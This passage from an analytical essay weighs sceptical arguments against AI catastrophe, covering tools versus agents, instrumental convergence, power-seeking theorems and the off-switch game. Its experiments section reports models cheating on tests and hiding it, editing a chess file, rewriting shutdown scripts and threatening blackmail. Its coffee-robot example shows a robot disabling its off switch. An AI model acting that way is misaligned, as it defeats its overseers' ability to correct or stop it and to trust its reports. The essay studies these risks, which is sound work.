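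Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails, and each test shows only whether the sample failed. If the temperatures are chosen at random, the program needs roughly a thousand results to find the answer to within a degree. If it picks the temperatures itself, it can halve the range each time, so ten tests are enough. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of ε can fall from being proportional to 1/ε to being proportional to log(1/ε). Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, but it became better than any human by playing against itself.

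This is a good argument about training, but it has little bearing on what developers must release. A program that picks its own test temperatures poses little threat, and AlphaGo acted only on a Go board. Drexler had already pointed out that developers can keep learning separate from use. Language models also acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, without taking actions. Gwern's economic argument is a stronger objection to the tool forecast, because it concerns what customers will pay for.

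A tool may even recommend that its owner turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the hypothetical case of an owner who asks a tool for the best plan they can carry out with the resources available. The most effective of those resources may be the AI itself, in which case the best plan is to let it act. The tool would not need to deceive the owner, who might read the proposal and reasonably agree.

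Drexler updated *Reframing Superintelligence* four years later to take account of language models. He thought the general picture had held up well, since companies were using language models to provide services such as translation, summaries and medical answers. But he had expected specialised systems, and a single model could do all of these things. This weakened his argument that a general agent would be too complicated to be worth building. He wrote that language models have no goals of their own but can readily play the part of a system that does, including one that proposes plans for world conquest. He still saw no good reason to want powerful general agents, but concluded that their development "seems likely".

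### Booking a trip

Karnofsky's two steps are easy to tell apart in Google Maps but much harder to tell apart in a system built on a language model, because other software can treat the model's text as either advice or a command. Suppose someone in London wants to visit Lisbon and uses the same model in five ways.

| Stage | What the system does | What the traveller still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Answers questions | Explains which airlines fly there and when fares are usually low | Everything else |
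| 2. Searches the web | Looks up fares, tries other dates when they are high, and lists the best | Chooses and books |
| 3. Uses a browser | Fills in the booking form and stops at the payment page | Checks the details and pays |
| 4. Has a payment card | Buys the ticket, choosing another flight if the first has sold out | Sets a spending limit |
| 5. Has standing instructions | Watches the traveller's calendar, and books or changes trips without a new request | Looks at the bill |

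The system is clearly a tool at stage 1 and clearly an agent at stage 4. Strictly speaking, it became an agent at stage 2, because it tried new searches in response to what it found. But Karnofsky would still have counted it as a tool at stage 2, since he let a tool take a few safe, predetermined actions to gather data, and the searches cost the traveller nothing. The first consequence that is expensive to reverse comes at stage 4.

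The model can be the same at stages 1 and 5. Stage 5 adds a browser, a card number and a program that starts the model every morning, so nobody can tell whether a model is a tool or an agent by examining the model alone. Karnofsky was right that the instruction to act is a separate part that developers can leave out. But because it is separate, someone else can easily add it, including a customer with no interest in AI safety.

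Stage 3 keeps Karnofsky's safeguard, but the safeguard may not last. A traveller who has approved forty correct bookings will probably not read the forty-first very carefully. As Gwern notes, the more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before following them. The traveller is then still formally in charge, but hardly better protected than at stage 4.

In the online magazine Persuasion, a software industry veteran defends a broader idea of a tool. He argues that programming languages have let people instruct computers in ever more convenient ways, and that typing a request to a chatbot is the latest step. When he tells his self-driving Tesla to take him to the grocery store, it interprets this as the local Safeway, where he usually shops. On this view, even the system at stage 5 is a program that the traveller wrote in English.

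This is a reasonable account of where the instruction came from, but a Python programmer normally specifies what the computer will do, while the man in the Tesla specifies only where he wants to go. The car determines when to brake and whether the shape ahead is a child. When an instruction is shorter and more general, the machine makes more of the decisions, and it helps less to know that a human wrote the instruction.

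### Agents at work in 2026

In August 2026, McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Companies are evidently adopting agents before most of them can show a profit from AI, which weakens the argument that buyers will wait for proven returns.

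AI developers have delegated more work to AI than most of their customers have. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is best treated as a rough guide. OpenAI announced the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

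AI developers want their systems to be agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites a January 2025 prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents might "join the workforce" that year. It also argues that training makes systems more like agents whether or not anyone intends it, because a system that is good at long and difficult tasks has to take some initiative. Its best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which programmers used to write code. The model sometimes cheated by writing code that returned the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem, even though its developers and users didn't want it to.

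A sceptic can fairly answer that a bad tool also does things its owner does not want, and that cheating on a test is far from escaping control. But users reported that this model hid some of its cheating, whereas a blunt saw fails in much the same way whoever is watching. People who check a tool's output usually assume that its errors are not designed to escape notice.

The prediction that buyers would prefer tools has therefore failed, and even the household servant that Schank thought everyone would want was an agent. A weaker version of Drexler's forecast has been more accurate. Most companies use agents for particular jobs, limit what they can access, and have people step in when they get stuck, which roughly matches the bounded services he described. The remaining disagreement is over how long companies will keep these limits if removing them saves money, and Gwern's arithmetic suggests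 that the saving will grow as agents get faster.

### Harm from a mere tool

Even if every AI system remains a tool, as sceptics argue, the risk would not necessarily be low, since people can use a tool to do harm, trust it when it is wrong, or give it a job it cannot do. A columnist for the South African technology site ITWeb, himself or herself sceptical of superintelligence, writes that AI "needs no ambitions of its own to cause major harm"; an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight is enough.

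*No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives an example of misplaced trust in AI. The column reports that American forces relied on AI to identify a target at the beginning of the Iran war, and that the target was a primary school. The attack killed as many as 180 people, most of them girls. The admiral in charge of US Central Command has said that humans will always make the final decision about what to shoot, and that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. If the column's account is right, the system was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it produced a recommendation and a person acted on it. But human approval is a safeguard only if the person has enough time and information to reject a bad recommendation, and a system that works in seconds tends to reduce both.

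Deliberate misuse does not require an agent either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) recounts how, in 2022, Urbina and colleagues took an AI system designed to find medicines and used it to look for poisons. The system generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. It only proposed molecules, and someone would still have had to make them.

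The Persuasion essay accepts that people could use AI to design contagious and deadly viruses, but argues that this danger exists without AI and that the same systems could develop vaccines quickly, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses. Better defences would reduce the risk, but they have to reach almost everyone, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. The essay also doesn't estimate how much AI helps the attacker, which researchers can measure.

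A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave 153 novices biology laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Some could consult language models, and the others had only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. This is the best evidence sceptics have on the subject. It suggests that most beginners fail because they lack hands-on practice, and that good written advice does not make up for this.

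But the trial cannot show that the models were useless. If the groups were about the same size, those percentages represent four people and five. By a rough calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with a model to about six points better. The models could therefore have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The models also dated from mid-2025, and no comparable laboratory result exists for those of 2026. Finally, the participants were novices, and people with laboratory training might gain more from advice because they already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

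The evidence on computer attacks is less comforting. OpenAI rates its models for several dangerous abilities, and the top rating is Critical. Under the April 2025 version of its rules, a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Seven months earlier, it had treated a model as High, the level below, for the first time, and only as a precaution.

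OpenAI restricted the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating is OpenAI's own and describes what the model can do, not how much damage anyone has done with it. Even so, the rating is hard to reconcile with the claim that a mere tool is a minor danger. But the model is not really a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because the rating is for a system that carries out an attack without waiting for approval.

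### Blaming the people

Many sceptics accept all of these examples and say they support the sceptical view, because a person chose the school as a target and a person would have to release the virus. The Los Angeles Times column concludes that "it's the humans, not the machines, you should be worried about". It cites Rand Corporation researchers who studied how AI might cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, and found that each route required human action. It also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was the fault of the people who failed to design safe conditions for the test.

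Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. The frailties they have in mind include limited attention and knowledge, bias, selfishness and recklessness, and the failures of whole organisations. In a slightly shortened form, their version of the argument is:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by correcting the relevant frailties, or by limiting their effects.
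3. They have good reasons to do this anyway, whatever they think about superintelligence.
4. There is therefore little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which AI takes over.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people were more careful, but they do not think the conclusion follows. People need to know which frailties matter before they can correct them, and finding out may require studying the scenarios that the argument sets aside. People could also correct frailties and study those scenarios at the same time.

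They are also unsure about the first premise. Several groups of researchers might each act sensibly, yet their results could be dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender can reply that combining them without enough thought is itself a frailty. But if every possible disaster counts as human frailty, the premise is true of all technology and we learn nothing about AI in particular from it. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may not be able to overcome their frailties well enough, and would probably get only one attempt with a superintelligent system.

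The argument also confuses blame with control. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel is to blame for the crash, but he has also lost control of the car. Mitchell may be right about who was at fault in July, but the agents still did something that the people responsible for them did not want. If disasters require careless people, the probability of a disaster depends on how many careless people have access to powerful systems, and the argument includes no reason to expect few of them.

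Mark Bishop shares Schank's doubts about machine understanding but fears autonomous weapons, and he explains both views in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*. He argues that computers will never match the whole of the human mind, for three reasons. The first is Searle's Chinese room argument against machine understanding. The second is that if running a program could make a robot conscious, a cup of tea would have to be conscious too. The third comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that mathematicians see some truths in a way that no program can reproduce. Bishop therefore rejects the idea that machines will surpass people and subdue them.

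But he is also a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and he worries most about poorly designed autonomous weapons facing each other. For example, two countries might patrol a border with armed drones that treat any sudden turn towards them as an attack. If one drone turns to avoid a bird, the other fires, and both sides' systems respond to the shots before an officer on either side looks at a screen. A human pilot might have hesitated because a war over nothing made no sense to him.

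Bishop does not estimate how likely this is, and much would depend on how many weapons the systems control and whether people have time to intervene. Governments could also keep people in charge of such decisions, as Drexler expected them to do for strategy. But the drones in this example are agents with no aims except the ones their owners gave them, and they are dangerous because they lack understanding.

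## Whether intelligent machines would seek power

Bishop's drones start a war while doing what their owners built them to do. Premise 3 of the argument for catastrophe is that some agents will instead pursue goals nobody intended, and will seek power as a means to them. Steven Pinker and Yann LeCun reject this premise because they think the desire for power comes from human evolution. Schank's remark that computers have no needs was a cruder version of the same idea.

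### An inheritance from primates

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something", he writes. In his view, people are clever and also want to defeat their rivals and amass resources because natural selection, which is a competition, gave them both traits. He thinks people who fear power-hungry machines have mistaken a circuit in the brain of one primate species for a feature of intelligence itself.

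LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same argument later that year in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They compare intelligence with horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males compete. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems never had to survive and reproduce, so on this view they have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people set.

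The elephants are good evidence that a clever animal need not want to dominate anyone. It is less clear that AI systems lack everything that made people ambitious. Training is a kind of selection, since it repeatedly adjusts a network in whatever direction raises its score. In Mounk's *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* (2026), the writer Robert Wright maintains that training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. But training rewards high scores, not survival or offspring, and gives no obvious reason to expect jealousy or a love of rank.

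An essay on the website Human Progress compares AI development to domestication, in which people make animals tamer by choosing which ones breed. The essay also warns against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects that kind of competition and argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that rival companies and armies will keep and copy the systems that do best for them, including ruthless ones. Domestication better describes what developers do now, though breeding also produces unwanted traits, such as bulldogs' breathing problems.

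Language models can also pick up human ambition more directly. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of people scheming, bargaining and trying to stay alive. A model can learn to imitate this behavior without having evolved it.

### The paperclip machine

In 2003, Nick Bostrom described the most famous example of a machine with a badly chosen goal. This hypothetical machine's highest aim is to make paperclips, and it is capable enough to turn the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. It would use people as material too, though it does not hate them.

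Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting" because they require people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require a machine that can rearrange matter and rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what its instructions mean. He also discusses a machine that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level, and one that covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces because it learned about happiness from photographs. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that a system with one goal and no regard for any other would be "artificially stupid". In September 2026 he still considered the paperclip machine preposterous.

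He was right about what machines would understand. If somebody asks a current chatbot for a plan to produce more paperclips, it doesn't suggest taking other people's cars for the metal, because it can tell what people normally mean. But a system may know what people meant and still pursue something else. A call-centre worker who earns a bonus for every call he finishes knows that the company wants him to help its customers, but he may still hang up on difficult callers.

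Pinker's two points are also in tension. If goals are separate from intelligence, a very intelligent system could have a silly goal, and he cannot call the system stupid because of that goal. His answer is that intelligence includes the ability to choose the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals. But a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips has no conflict to resolve. However good it was at weighing goals, it would ignore human welfare because human welfare was not one of its goals.

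His doubts about the designers are harder to dismiss. No sane company would order a machine to make as many paperclips as possible and then give it control of the world's factories. But developers train language models by rewarding some kinds of behaviour and then testing the result, rather than by specifying a goal directly, so a model could end up with a bad goal because they made an ordinary mistake about what the rewards had taught it.

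### Power as a means

Pinker's claim that goals are separate from intelligence is very close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Because it concerns only what is possible, it does not show that a dangerous goal is likely, but it does imply that a machine would not necessarily become kind by becoming more intelligent.

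Different goals may still call for the same means, which is the idea of instrumental convergence in premise 3. Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He reasoned that a chess-playing robot cannot win games while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom's list of common means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and gaining resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that catastrophe was the default outcome.

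Marvin Minsky suggested a similar case, in which a machine told to solve the Riemann Hypothesis converts the planet into computers to help with the calculation. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, an AI system has now helped to solve it without taking over the planet's resources. This is only one case, but it suggests that a very hard goal does not always require much power.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of an exchange that followed the 2019 article, Stuart Russell says it is trivial to construct a mathematical model in which a coffee-fetching robot disables a human who might switch it off. A milder version, in which the robot disables only the switch, shows how this works.

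Suppose the robot gets one point for delivering the coffee and nothing otherwise. There is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and otherwise it always succeeds, so its chance of success is 90 per cent. Disabling the switch before it sets out would remove the risk of shutdown but carry a 1 per cent chance of damaging the robot, raising its chance of success to 99 per cent. A robot that values only success would therefore disable the switch, even though it has no fear of death and no wish to rule anyone.

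Zador replied that attacking people is unlikely to be the best plan in reality, because they will retaliate. If disabling the switch carries a 20 per cent chance that an angry owner smashes the robot, its chance of success falls to about 79 per cent, and it does better to leave the switch alone. This protection lasts only while people can retaliate, which requires the robot to be fairly weak. Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its switch instead of killing anybody, but Russell pointed out that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off.

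LeCun argued that instrumental goals, those adopted as a means to other goals, are much weaker than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate each other. But people work, lie and occasionally kill for money, even though nobody is born wanting it and it is useful only for getting other things. Orangutans may not seek power over each other because it would help with few of their plans.

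### What would stop the robot

LeCun had better replies than the one about orangutans. He said that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself and its owner can turn it off. He also thought engineers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of its objective. He compared Russell's worry to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the coffee robot as a forecast, because several small changes to its design reverse its decision.

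| What the robot is like | Value of leaving the switch | Value of disabling it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It values only success | 0.90 | 0.99 | Disables it |
| It accepts any plan that works at least 85% of the time | Good enough | Good enough | Has no reason to disable it |
| It loses 0.2 points for interfering with its controls | 0.90 | 0.79 | Leaves it |
| It plans as if nobody will press the switch | 1.00 | 0.99 | Leaves it |
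| Training has taught it to value deferring to people, at 0.5 points | 1.40 | 0.99 | Leaves it |

None of these designs is certain to work. The robot that is satisfied with 85 per cent has no reason to disable the switch, but it also has no reason to leave it alone. Its task is also short, and it has no goal left to pursue once the coffee arrives, whereas a system that runs a company's computers for years always has more to do.

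The penalty works only if engineers can define interference. A robot that loses points for touching its switch might lock the kitchen door so that nobody else can reach the switch. The penalty must also exceed what the robot gains by disabling the switch. If the coffee is worth ten points instead of one, that gain is 0.9 points, and a penalty of 0.2 is no longer enough.

A robot that plans as if its off switch will never matter won't try to stop people from using it. But the robot won't protect the switch either, and may cut its wire to shorten a route to the kitchen. If a robot is instead trained to value deference, it is hard to check that it has acquired this preference and not merely learned to behave well in the situations that arose in training.

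Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, works out the mathematics. Suppose a robot earns one point for delivering coffee but would scald a child one time in ten, losing five points. The owner presses the off switch only when the robot is about to scald the child. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee nine times in ten and is stopped the other time, for an average of 0.9 points. If it disables the switch, the average falls to about 0.4. The robot therefore has a reason to let the owner stop it. It loses this reason if it becomes sure that it knows better than the owner, or if the owner presses the switch more or less at random.

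In *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, the columnist Drew Clark objects to the assumption that an agent must always weigh up consequences. Clark prefers Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as a means. A machine that followed such a rule would not compare 0.90 with 0.99. Most people are a little like this, since they do not weigh up whether to rob their neighbours. Developers would still have to instil the rule through training, which is the only method anyone has.

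The participants in the 2019 debate came close to agreeing on this point. LeCun insisted that people must be able to change a machine's objective when it causes trouble, and mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks for this reason. Russell answered that Facebook had given a very powerful system the wrong objective, which was what he feared. The episode supports both of them, because Facebook made the mistake and then corrected it. Facebook's software did nothing to prevent the correction, but an agent pursuing a goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed.

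Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio also worried that someone would release a machine without the safeguards, out of stupidity or greed. LeCun's argument about brakes is weakest against this worry, because it is about what sensible engineers would do.

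### Two senses of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon doubt that the argument is valid. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), they reduce it to two claims: that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both claims are plausible only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

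Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" means different things in the claim about losing control and in the orthogonality thesis. In the claim about losing control, it means general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, but at a higher level. That includes thinking about goals, as when a person asks whether her career is worth the trouble and decides that it isn't. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with only instrumental intelligence may pursue paperclips forever, but Müller and Cannon see no reason to think it would surpass people at everything. A machine with general intelligence might, but it could also ask whether paperclips are worth making.

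If they are right, the two claims cannot together support an argument for catastrophe. They accept that a badly designed instrumental system could cause very significant damage, but they do not attribute that damage to superintelligence.

The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the standard argument in a reply. A machine may be able to think about its goals without having any reason to change them. If it asks whether it should stop making paperclips, it would judge the answer by the number of paperclips, and so conclude that it should continue. Müller and Cannon's argument requires the machine to find reasons that would move it regardless of what it already wants. Philosophers have argued since Hume and Kant about whether such reasons exist, even for people.

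Taking control probably would not require reflection about ends either. If a system predicts and plans better than people in every field, including politics and war, its intelligence is general in range but still entirely instrumental. It might never consider whether its goal was worthwhile and still outmanoeuvre people who did. Müller and Cannon have found a real gap in arguments that move from the claim that a machine is cleverer than people to the claim that it cannot question its orders, but a defender can close the gap by specifying the machine's abilities.

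### What the theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to replace intuitions about power with a proof. They used Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on its current state. Their theorem concerns the proportion of possible rewards for which the best plan keeps the agent's options open.

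A robot can go left, to a switch that turns it off for good, or right, to a hall with three rooms, where it can stay in any one of them. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states (off, and the three rooms), and in 18 of them the highest reward is in one of the rooms. A robot that plans perfectly and maximises its long-run average reward will therefore avoid being switched off in three-quarters of the cases. With 99 rooms instead of three, it will do so in 99 per cent of cases.

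Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, on average, over many possible rewards. In simplified form,

Power(s) = E[V*(s)]

where V*(s) is the best average reward the agent can get starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, and a hall with k rooms has a power of k/(k + 1), or 3/4 for three rooms.

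The proof is sound, but it assumes that the agent knows its environment completely and always makes the best possible choice. "Most" means most of the ways of rearranging rewards among states, which may not resemble the goals that training produces. The models contain a single agent, so power here means having options, and a robot can gain it by entering a hall with three doors, without taking anything from anyone. In later work with Prasad Tadepalli, Turner dropped the assumption of perfect planning and extended the result to other ways of making decisions, provided that they can be redirected towards different goals in a certain way.

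Turner has since warned against using the theorem as evidence about real AI systems. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that a reward in training strengthens whatever computation came before it and need not become the system's goal. A dog that gets biscuits for fetching slippers may just learn to fetch slippers, so working out how it could get the most biscuits, perhaps by breaking into the cupboard, is a poor way to predict what it will do. In his *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner often agreed with Russell and Bengio and granted that LeCun and Zador made some good points, but he thought the discussion was so confused that it might disorient a newcomer.

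In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study a similar question. He imagined a perfectly rational agent with random desires and looked for choices it would be more likely than average to make. He found that such an agent would tend to prefer choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more options later. The second of these biases is on Bostrom's list. Gallow found no general bias towards the other items he examined from the list, which were survival, self-improvement and acquiring resources.

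The bias against chance is the least obvious of these. Suppose an agent can choose between two definite outcomes and a lottery over many others. Because the lottery mixes good results with bad ones, its value to the agent will be close to average. It is the best choice only if both definite outcomes are worse than average, which happens about a quarter of the time. Each definite outcome is best about three-eighths of the time. This bias is real, but it falls far short of showing that the agent would try to conquer the world.

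A bias also has to be strong to matter when an agent has many options. If an agent has a thousand plans and one involves wiping out humanity, a bias that makes that plan ten times as likely as each of the others raises its chance from 0.1 per cent to about 1 per cent. Gallow concludes that convergence gives, at best, weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who claims that almost any goal leads to disaster. It is less reassuring about the systems companies build, because companies do not choose goals at random. Most random desires would concern things nobody has thought about, such as the exact position of a grain of sand, and money would not help much with those, though it helps a good deal with increasing profits or winning a war. But companies also try to include goals such as obeying the law, which random desires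 would almost never include.

David Thorstad argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that even if many agents would benefit from more resources or options, this does not show that they would pursue enough of them to disempower humanity permanently. People who save for retirement also gain options, for example, but very few commit robbery to build their savings. Some machines might still go that far, but expecting them to do so requires a further argument that the power-seeking theorems do not provide.

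Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, doubts that the idea was ever clear enough to support any prediction. Arepo, who claims no expertise, groups it with other predictions made before there was any evidence, which have a very poor record, and quotes Gallow's remark that the dangers of AI are "not easily identified from the armchair". This caution applies to both sides, since Pinker's argument about primates and machines also relies on armchair reasoning.

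### What experiments have found

Programs exploited loopholes long before they could understand instructions. In a comment on the 2015 blog post *Should we fear AI?*, a reader described two early cases. One program had to design a jointed robot that would cover as much ground as possible in a short time, and it produced a tall tower that fell over. Another had to design a circuit that generated a smooth wave, and it built an aerial that picked up the wave from a nearby source. Neither program had any desires, and both fit Pinker's description of stupid machines quite well.

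The models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 usually understood what people wanted but sometimes did something else. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests. When the research group Palisade told models to beat a strong chess engine, a few edited the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. OpenAI found that penalising a model for mentioning a plan to cheat in its written reasoning could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it. Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, concludes that current training produces models that want high scores and will lie and manipulate people to get them. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, adds that no available remedy is reliable yet.

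Other experiments tested self-preservation directly. Palisade gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models rewrote the shutdown program, in a few cases even after being told to allow the shutdown. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, models handling a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to replace them and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to expose the affair.

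These results count against the claim that a machine will never interfere with its own shutdown unless someone gives it a survival instinct. They are much weaker evidence that models seek power, because the experimenters designed the situations to leave few alternatives, and the models mostly acted in ways that helped with their task. Christiano says that even the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not see people as obstacles or try to take over completely, though he thinks the attack otherwise unfolded much as an attempted takeover would.

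### Goals or stories

Sceptics can explain much of this behaviour without assuming that the models have their own goals. Much of what people have written about AI is science fiction, and Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* (2026), mentions the idea that models learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave. A model that reads emails about an affair and a threatened computer may simply be continuing the story as science fiction would.

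*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader criticism of research on scheming AI. It compares this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, when researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into what the animals did. It calls for proper control conditions and less talk of what models "want". Researchers at Google DeepMind re-examined the shutdown experiment and suspected that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When the researchers specified that the shutdown did, the models they tested complied. Palisade, however, reported that some models still resisted after it clarified the instructions.

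Researchers could test these explanations by changing the scenario. An agent that pursues a goal, like the coffee robot, should interfere with its off switch when shutdown would prevent it from reaching the goal, but not when another machine will finish the job just as well. If a model is instead following a story, its behaviour should change when researchers keep the incentives the same but replace the affair and the countdown with dull administrative language. A goal-seeking agent should behave the same way in both versions. If a confusing prompt causes the behaviour, a clear prompt should stop it.

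Researchers can also remove writing about dangerous AI from a model's training data. Turner has warned that such writing may teach models to be dangerous. If models trained without it behave much better after the same later training, the writing is probably part of the cause. If they still learn to tamper with tests and off switches because this earned high scores in training, the writing can't be the whole explanation.

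A third kind of evidence is whether the model believes the situation is real. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in about 55 per cent of cases when it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was a test. We would expect the opposite if the model had been play-acting because it recognised a test. The result is not decisive, because a model acting out a story might also write that the story is real. Looking for the belief in the model's internal processing would be better, but the methods for doing so are still unreliable.

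The sceptical reading does not make the behaviour safe, since an agent that empties a bank account because computers do so in films has still emptied it. But the reading does affect what to expect next. Someone can correct a confusing instruction or change the training text, and a model that is only following a story may drop its plan when the scene changes, whereas a model with a lasting goal would look for another way to reach it.

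The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* (2026) makes a related objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote that whether the chess program Stockfish really "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The essay argues that the answer affects what one should predict. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about play on the chessboard, where anybody can predict that Stockfish will protect its queen without deciding what it wants. But Stockfish has never tried to stop anyone from closing the program, as a person desperate to win might. Whether newer systems resemble Stockfish in this respect depends on how far their goals extend beyond the task, which researchers can test without deciding whether a machine really wants anything.

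## Whether greater intelligence would bring decisive power

Premise 4 of the argument for catastrophe is that agents with unintended goals can gain enough power to do great damage. The power matters because a chess program that tried to stop people from closing it would still be harmless if it could only move pieces on a board. People who fear AI often infer Premise 4 from intelligence alone. Nick Bostrom told an NPR interviewer in 2015 that people have power over other animals because of their intelligence, so machines more intelligent than people could be very powerful relative to them. His example was the gorilla, whose fate depends on what people do. *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, objects that the comparison suggests helplessness without identifying the abilities that would produce it or explaining how those abilities would become power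 over people who resist.

Some sceptics doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can keep growing. Others think AI cannot improve itself fast enough to outpace people, or that factories, laboratories and governments would constrain even a highly intelligent machine.

### One ability or many

In September 2026, Steven Pinker declined Scott Alexander's challenge to a public debate about AI and put his case in an open letter instead. In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

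Alexander answered that he needed no theory of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point they will pass people. He added that Pinker himself accepts a general factor of ability in people, which psychologists call *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and *g* is what the scores have in common. Psychologists have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Alexander writes that the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in either. Models are still much better at some tasks than at others, but he expects even their weakest abilities to pass the human level as they continue to improve.

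Pinker had already rejected the comparison with human test scores in the exchange that Aaronson published in 2022. He called *g* "completely irrelevant to AI" because, he said, it measures differences among people within the narrow human range and has no theory behind it. Data on AI models are more relevant, and researchers have now collected a good deal of them.

To see how much a set of tests has in common, statisticians calculate how much of the variation in scores they could reproduce from a single number for each model. If there are *K* tests and every pair has the same correlation *r*, the share is

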